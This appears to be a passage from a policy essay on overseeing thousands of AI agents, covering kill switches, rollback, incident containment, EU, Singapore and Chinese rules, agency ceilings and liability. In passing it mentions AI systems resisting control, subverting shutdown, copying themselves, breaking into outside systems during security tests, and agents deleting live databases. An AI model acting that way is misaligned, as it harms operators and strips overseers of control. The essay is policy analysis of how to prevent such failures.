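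### Will kill switches and rollback work for agents?

*Regulating AI Agents* gives a reason to doubt each of these tools. A kill switch that shuts a system down after certain events works only if someone can specify those events in advance, and agents often work in situations that nobody foresaw. Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, so it needs a clearly defined safe state, and there may not be one for agents that take irreversible actions.

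The objection to kill switches applies mainly to automatic ones, since a person can stop a system for a reason nobody had foreseen. Even an automatic switch can respond to an effect whose cause nobody predicted. A breaker that trips when too many servers are out of service works equally well whether the cause is a false alarm, a bad update or an attack.

Other kinds of harm don't show up in such measurements. An agent that sends one customer's records to another may appear to be sending an ordinary email. Harm can also build up through a series of steps that each seem reasonable. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. A task at the cloud company takes a step every two minutes, so the engineer would get about seven minutes' warning, which is still too little for someone who needs ten minutes to respond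 but enough for an automatic pause.

The objection to rollback, that some actions can't be fully undone, is harder to answer. An engineer can restore a changed setting from a copy. If an agent orders 200 servers by mistake, the company can cancel the order, though it may have to pay a fee. If the agent emails a false warning to every customer, the company can only send a correction. Nobody can recall customer records once a stranger has copied them.

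Rollback can also destroy good work. Returning a database to its state at two o'clock removes every genuine order made since then, along with the bad changes. If the company had recorded what each bad change replaced, it could reverse only those changes, but other tasks may already have built on them. If the response takes ten minutes, engineers might have to sort through 10,000 actions.

The company can make some irreversible actions reversible by delaying their final effect. It could keep every deleted backup in a hidden store for 30 days, or hold routine emails for 15 minutes before sending them. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake and respond. Fifteen minutes is enough for an error that sets off an alert at once. Thirty days may be too short for a missing backup, because people may not look for it until a database fails. Actions that are irreversible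 and can't be delayed should need approval beforehand.

### Managing an incident

Gruetzemacher proposes a plan for catastrophic losses of control in which responders first contain the system by cutting off something it needs, such as computers, networks or electricity. They then neutralise the threat by removing its cause, and only afterwards lift the containment. Recovery deals with the damage from both the incident and the response. The plan doesn't rely on a single switch or on fully undoing what the system did.

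For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that people set up in advance and can reset quickly. If an AI system deliberately resists control, people would need a planned series of increasingly severe measures. The mildest include closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next are shutting down networks and denying the AI system computing power. The most extreme is shutting down critical infrastructure, which could itself be catastrophic and makes sense only if the alternative is worse.

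A single company can prepare for the mildest cases, and the same order of steps applies. If responders lift containment before removing the cause, the problem returns, which is roughly what happened to OpenAI on 7 July.

Gruetzemacher leaves out how people detect and verify an incident, and argues that the response should still work if they do this badly. That is reasonable for a circuit breaker, which can act before anyone knows the cause, but less convincing where people have to decide. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders investigated an alert but misjudged how serious it was.

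The plan does address people's reluctance to stop a system that others depend on. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable. The cloud company could find out whether it is by stopping the tasks in one group of 100 servers every month and having engineers do the urgent work by hand. The drill would also measure the real response time and reveal any task that kept running.

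Someone also needs clear authority to cut back or pause the use of a model. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' public safety plans identify a person or body who can expand a model's use, but no one who can reduce or pause it. The companies may have settled this privately, but outsiders can't check.

The cloud company could let any engineer on duty pause the system, and require two people to approve a restart once they have identified the cause. Restarting only one group at first would still be wise. If they are wrong about the cause and need ten minutes to notice, a group of 100 tasks will take 500 actions in that time, while all 2,000 tasks would take 10,000 actions.

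## What laws and policy proposals require

The cloud company could adopt every limit described so far without a law requiring it. Law matters most when an operator doesn't want to adopt limits, either because they cost money or because someone else would bear the harm. To judge a rule, it helps to know what it limits, who has to comply, how anyone would discover a breach, and whether it accounts for how many tasks run at once. Existing rules are weakest on the last point.

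### The EU's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. Its Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, override its output and stop it in a safe state.

No company has to comply yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it, partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the Council of the EU's June press release, *Artificial Intelligence*. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the postponement took effect.

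A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for use in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The cloud company's maintenance agents would probably not be high-risk, unless they served as safety components of critical digital infrastructure. The same 2,000 agents would be high-risk if they screened job applicants. The duty therefore depends on what the agents are for, regardless of how many there are.

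*Regulating AI Agents* cites a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI by risk. Draft guidelines from the European Commission would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer wouldn't be enough if such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

The Act is also much stricter with providers than with deployers, the organisations that use the system. A provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must assign competent people, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear. However, *Regulating AI Agents* finds no clear duty for the deployer to carry out the provider's measures. If an orchestrator came with instructions to keep ten reviewers on duty, it is unclear whether a company that kept only one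 would break the law.

#### Must a person review each action?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably does not require a person to review every action an AI system takes. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of the article but defeat its purpose. The article's text also supports a looser reading. Legislators explicitly required that at least two people generally confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, but they set no such rule for other systems.

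Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people can do much of their oversight before an agent acts. The person in charge writes rules, values and conditions for escalation, and the agent plans and works within them. Afterwards, the person reads the logs and the agent's justifications, then revises the rules. An engineer at the cloud company might write that keeping customers online matters more than saving disk space, that no task may delete the last copy of anything, and that the agent must escalate if it can't tell whether a copy is the last.

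Written rules suit a large system because one set can cover 2,000 tasks, but a mistake in them would affect all 2,000. Baum and colleagues identify four points where the approach can fail: when people write the rules, when the rules are translated into something the agent can follow, when the agent has to comply with them, and when people inspect the results afterwards. They also discuss the risk that people will have only an illusion of control. They think their approach is arguably in line with Article 14, and it probably is if the company keeps its monitoring and its off switch. Rules alone would be a much weaker defence, since the article separately requires that people can monitor the system and stop it.

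How these requirements apply to subagents is unsettled. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that an output may come from a chain of agents whose intermediate results no person sees. A European standard in preparation will have to define effective oversight for such chains. But nobody has published tested measures of how well people oversee several agents at once, so a regulator would have trouble checking whether a company met the standard.

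#### How a breach would come to light

Authorities will learn of breaches from complaints, whistleblowers, investigations, and companies' filings and incident reports. Their powers will include inspecting companies unannounced and ordering them to take a system off the market. However, a provider has to report a serious incident only if someone can establish a causal link to its AI system, which is difficult when a model, an orchestrator and an outside tool caused the harm together.

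Regulators may also be understaffed. National authorities will do most of the enforcement for high-risk systems, and Germany's draft law proposed the equivalent of 100 full-time staff. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, had about 125 staff in late 2025 for all its work. METR, which concentrates almost entirely on risks from agents, has about 30.

The Act's rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models come closer to addressing the problem of scale. A voluntary code of practice, signed by 24 developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, explains how to comply with them. The code lists coordination failures and collusion between AI systems among the sources of risk that developers should consider, but gives little guidance on how to deal with them. It doesn't discuss emergency stops or other specific ways of controlling agents.

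### Rules outside the EU

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator IMDA, acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale. It advises companies to require approval at significant checkpoints and to audit whether the approvals still work. It also advises them to monitor how often reviewers override an agent and how long they take to respond, which would help identify a reviewer who approves everything within two seconds.

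One of IMDA's case studies shows how such advice works in a small system. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Agents handle about 60% of the requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. Agents don't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. These shares wouldn't work for the cloud company, which would need 300 reviewers on duty if 30% of its 60,000 actions an hour needed approval.

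Singapore's framework for agentic AI is voluntary. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance for organisations.

Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three Chinese government bodies issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. The guidelines, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, divide decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those an agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent decides and the final say over it. If an agent took 1,000 actions a minute, these rights would mean little unless the user could exercise them over whole classes of action. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to determine the permitted uses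 and can impose filing requirements, tests and recalls. Agents for office work and entertainment will rely mostly on self-assessment and industry rules.

The May guidelines direct regulators more than they bind companies, and more detailed rules are following. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes a further regulatory development on agents in July. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation* records a draft guide on security when agents interact, with comments due by 12 August.

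In the United States, California and New York have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that these duties depend on the developer's characteristics, not on how anyone uses a system. They apply to a company such as OpenAI but wouldn't to the cloud company, however many agents it ran. In 2023, the UK government chose to leave AI mainly to existing regulators, such as those for finance and medicines.

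#### Does any country cap the number of agents?

The EU's AI Act, Singapore's framework and China's May guidelines contain no known cap on how many AI agents may run at once. A cap is harder to rule out in the United States and the UK, where states and sector regulators make many of the rules. Aviation authorities, for instance, already limit how many drones one operator may fly.

| | Who must comply | How a breach would come to light | Number of agents |
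|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 14 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | Filings, incident reports, complaints, inspections | No known cap |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody, because it is voluntary | A company's own audits | Warns of uncontrolled growth, no known cap |
| China's May guidelines | Depends on the sector | Filing and testing in sensitive sectors, self-assessment elsewhere | Encourages research on cooperation between agents, no known cap |

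IMDA's warning about agent sprawl, or uncontrolled growth in agents, comes closest to a rule about numbers. A company could respond by keeping a list of its agents so that it knows how many it has, though this wouldn't limit them.

### Proposals to limit the agents themselves

#### Ceilings on agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want regulators to limit agency directly, much as they limit emissions from cars. They treat agency as separate from intelligence and give it three dimensions:

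- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system sticks to its own preferences from one task to the next.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking a person.
- Goal persistence is how long it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

Boddy and Joseph propose training one probe to read, from the numbers a model produces as it works, how strongly each trait is present, and a second to find the direction in which those numbers move as the trait grows. Software could then adjust the trait as the model runs:

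New numbers = old numbers + α × v

Here *v* is the direction that the second probe found, and α sets how far to push. A controller would adjust α until the first probe's reading reached the target. The person in charge would see only a slider for each trait.

If this worked, regulators could require a standard test before deployment and set lower limits in riskier fields. Insurers could charge more for systems with more agency. The law would forbid further development or deployment of systems above a fixed ceiling.

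Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that the method still needs testing. Nobody knows whether the three traits can be separated from competence, since an agent that gives up easily will also fix fewer servers. Boddy and Joseph suggest that agents in critical infrastructure could combine high persistence, for reliability, with little independence. This could be risky, because the models that broke into outside systems during security tests did so while persistently trying to finish the tests. A regulator would also need access to the model's internals, and someone who had downloaded the model could remove the controls.

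The bigger gap for large systems is that a ceiling applies to each agent separately, so 2,000 agents with very little agency could still restart 2,000 servers in the same minute. A group may also do things that none of its members can. ExxonMobil, for example, rated a whole system above each of its subagents.

#### No fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and other researchers at Hugging Face argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people grows as people give up control. By "fully autonomous", the researchers meant systems that can write and run their own code without predefined limits. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it.

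The objection is that a ban on full autonomy would stop very little. Most coding agents write and run their own code within some set of limits, so a developer could always argue that they aren't fully autonomous. The cloud company's agents, for example, would be legal because a gateway checks their requests. A ban on all agents would be clearer but would also forbid the maintenance work that people want agents to do. Using Scientist AI instead of agents would also mean giving up that work, although it might suit research such as the Navier–Stokes problem, where the product is an explanation.

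#### No copying without approval

In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites research that Anthropic published in October 2026, which suggests that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If so, data centre owners couldn't enforce the ban alone.

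Such a ban must define copying carefully. An orchestrator that starts 100 subagents from the same model is, in a sense, making 100 copies. If the ban covered these copies, it would forbid most of the products described here unless a person approved each copy. Ordinary subagents would be legal if it covered only copies on computers that the operator hadn't authorised, and so would the 8,420 subagents that one careless request could start.

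The approval could instead cover a number of copies and a place to run them. For example, an engineer might approve up to 100 subagents on the company's own servers for one day. Any copy beyond that number, or anywhere else, would break the rule. The ban would then become a concurrency cap that each operator sets for itself, and logs of new instances would provide evidence of a breach. Like any cap, it would do little about models that anyone can download.

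#### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. It has not become law. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

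Nobody would be allowed to develop or deploy such a system. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had set rules and begun reviewing models. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. Individuals who tried to get around the bans could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolution.

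The first definition is the bill's weakest point. Current models already match or exceed most people on a very wide range of mental tasks, so a court could read the ban as covering products that more than a billion people use. But a narrower definition would require the agency to recognise a dangerous system before anyone had finished building it. Supporters can reply that a definition that is too broad would ban some useful products, while one that is too narrow might allow a disaster that leaves no chance to correct it. How persuasive that is depends on how likely one thinks such a disaster is.

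The bill doesn't limit the number of agents, but if 10,000 agents count as one "system" under its wording, the group might qualify as superintelligent when no single agent would. A developer would then need to know how its model performs in groups to tell whether running it that way was legal.

### Legal limits inside the infrastructure

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that software check whether an action is lawful before an agent takes it. The proposal would register each agent to an identified person or organisation and attach a "smart legal instrument" to it, a document that both people and software can read, stating what the agent may do and on whose behalf. A clause in the document would incorporate the laws and court decisions that apply to each act, in the version in force at the time.

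When a supplier's agent tried to order 200 servers, for instance, the software would check the agent's spending limit and any rules that applied to the purchase. Withdrawing the agent's authority would work as a legal kill switch, because every organisation that checked the register would refuse the agent. Breaches would be easier to find than under most other proposals, since each check would leave a record.

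A program can check simple rules, such as whether an order is under $10,000 or an agent's authority has expired. Much of the law requires judgement. Whether a precaution was "reasonable", for example, depends on the facts, and lawyers disagree about it for years. The proposal includes a way to evaluate the meaning of such clauses as the agent acts, but any software that did this could be wrong. If it misread one clause, it would repeat the error for every agent that relied on it, and might stop thousands of lawful tasks or approve thousands of unlawful ones. It seems safer to automate only the clear limits and escalate the rest.

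A registry could also support a cap, because it would show how many agents each person had registered. But agents would still be hard to count. *Law at the Speed of AI* defines an agent broadly enough to include a system of several agents acting together, so the cloud company might register 2,000 agents separately or register them all as one.

### Who answers for thousands of agents?

Suppose an orchestrator changes an engineer's "90 days" to "nine days", and its 100 subagents delete backups that customers still need. The engineer is supervising 2,000 tasks and doesn't notice. The customers would normally claim against the company, because employers are generally liable for their employees' work and the engineer couldn't pay for the loss.

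A company whose AI agent causes harm couldn't avoid liability by blaming the agent. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that the company also couldn't defend itself by claiming the harm was unforeseeable. In negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if people could foresee that general kind of harm, even if nobody could predict exactly how it would happen. Agents have already deleted live databases, so a company should expect that its own agents might do the same.

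Courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm, so a company probably has to take more care as it runs more tasks. One check at the gateway costs about the same to build for 20 tasks as for 2,000, but it can prevent far more damage in the larger system.

#### Dividing responsibility among the companies involved

The cloud company might try to recover its loss from its suppliers. If the orchestrator misread numbers for many customers, its supplier is probably at fault. If the company let an orchestrator delete backups with no required delay or approval, the company bears more of the blame. The model's developer would bear more responsibility if the error came from the model and the developer had known about it and warned no one.

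The AI Act assigns duties to the same parties in advance. A company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then provide documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out adapting the system in this way. Companies that make the tools agents use mostly fall outside the Act's categories. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the result as a many-hands problem, in which each party knows and controls part of the system and nobody is responsible for the whole.

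The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It shares responsibility for managing risks from agents among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, because none of them can make agents reliable alone. When a duty is shared this widely, though, each party may leave it to the others. The report also sets out ten principles, including least privilege, interruptibility and stability when many agents interact. The principles aren't binding, and Bengio and colleagues say that practices for systems of many agents are still being researched.

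#### Should whoever runs the orchestrator be strictly liable?

The law could avoid much of this difficulty by holding whoever runs the orchestrator responsible for everything its subagents do. That party decides how to divide the job and how many subagents to start, and it can stop them all, so it is best placed to prevent them from failing together. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls it an open question whether that party should be strictly liable, meaning liable even if it took reasonable care. Under strict liability, a customer wouldn't have to identify which of several thousand actions was careless.

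The main objection is the size of the risk, which might lead companies to give up on useful agents if they couldn't limit or insure what they might owe. Insurance works best when few customers claim at once, but an insurer whose 1,000 customers all used the same model could receive 1,000 claims on the same day. Insurers might respond by requiring different models or smaller compartments, which would be a useful side effect, or they might exclude agents from coverage altogether.

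Baum and colleagues defend a milder, moral version of the idea. They argue that the person who sets an agent's rules must answer to those it harms, even if that person did nothing wrong, because they had the chance to take precautions. Answering means giving reasons, which is much less than paying for all the damage. One engineer could give reasons for 2,000 tasks if the records were good enough. But it would be unfair for a company to name an engineer as the responsible person without giving them the power to reduce the number of tasks.

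A developer may also owe a duty of care to people who never used its product. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the Hugging Face incident. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety. If the case reaches a judgment, it could help establish how much care a developer owes when it runs thousands of agents in a test.

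### Will those who accept limits lose to those who don't?

Every rule described here faces the complaint that firms and countries that accept limits will fall behind those that refuse them. This complaint influences governments. When the Council of the EU approved the delay to Article 14, it presented the change as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Geopolitechs sums up China's approach as deploying agents first and governing them along the way.

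The complaint is wrong about some limits, because they save the operator money. For example, the fully shared flaw costs the cloud company an average of $2,000 per run. If compartments and staggered updates confined each failure to one group of 100 tasks, the average would fall to $100. A company that paid $500 per run for this protection would still save a net $1,400 per run.

Now suppose customers bear nine tenths of the loss. The protection still costs the company $500 a run but saves it only $190, so a rival without it has costs that are $310 lower. In this case the complaint is right about a company that acts alone, which is a good argument for a law. If every company had to buy the protection, or pay for all the damage it caused, the rival would lose its advantage.

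The AI Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so a foreign company can't undercut European companies in the EU by ignoring the rules, though it could still do so in other countries.

China plans filing requirements, tests and recalls in sensitive sectors, so the complaint is exaggerated where it relies on rival countries accepting no limits. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that people can control agents with computing quotas, credit ceilings, access permissions and shutdown mechanisms, much the same limits that Western researchers propose. Bengio and colleagues write that doubts about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to using agents. A country whose agents were easier to trust might therefore use more of them.

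The complaint is strongest against limits that slow down research. A country that held its own researchers to 100 agents at a time would give up an advantage on problems like Navier–Stokes, and it would have trouble checking whether other countries had done the same, because from outside, 10,000 agents in a data centre look much like any other heavy computing job. A cap like that would need an international agreement with inspections. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek agreements against superintelligence and to back them with export controls, but they don't explain in their summary how anyone would verify compliance.

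Cooperation on safety research is easier to start. Bengio and colleagues argue that rivals can share much of this research with little or no loss of competitive advantage, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. If one company discovers that a model update makes thousands of agents fail together, it can warn competitors who may be running the same model and lose almost nothing by doing so.
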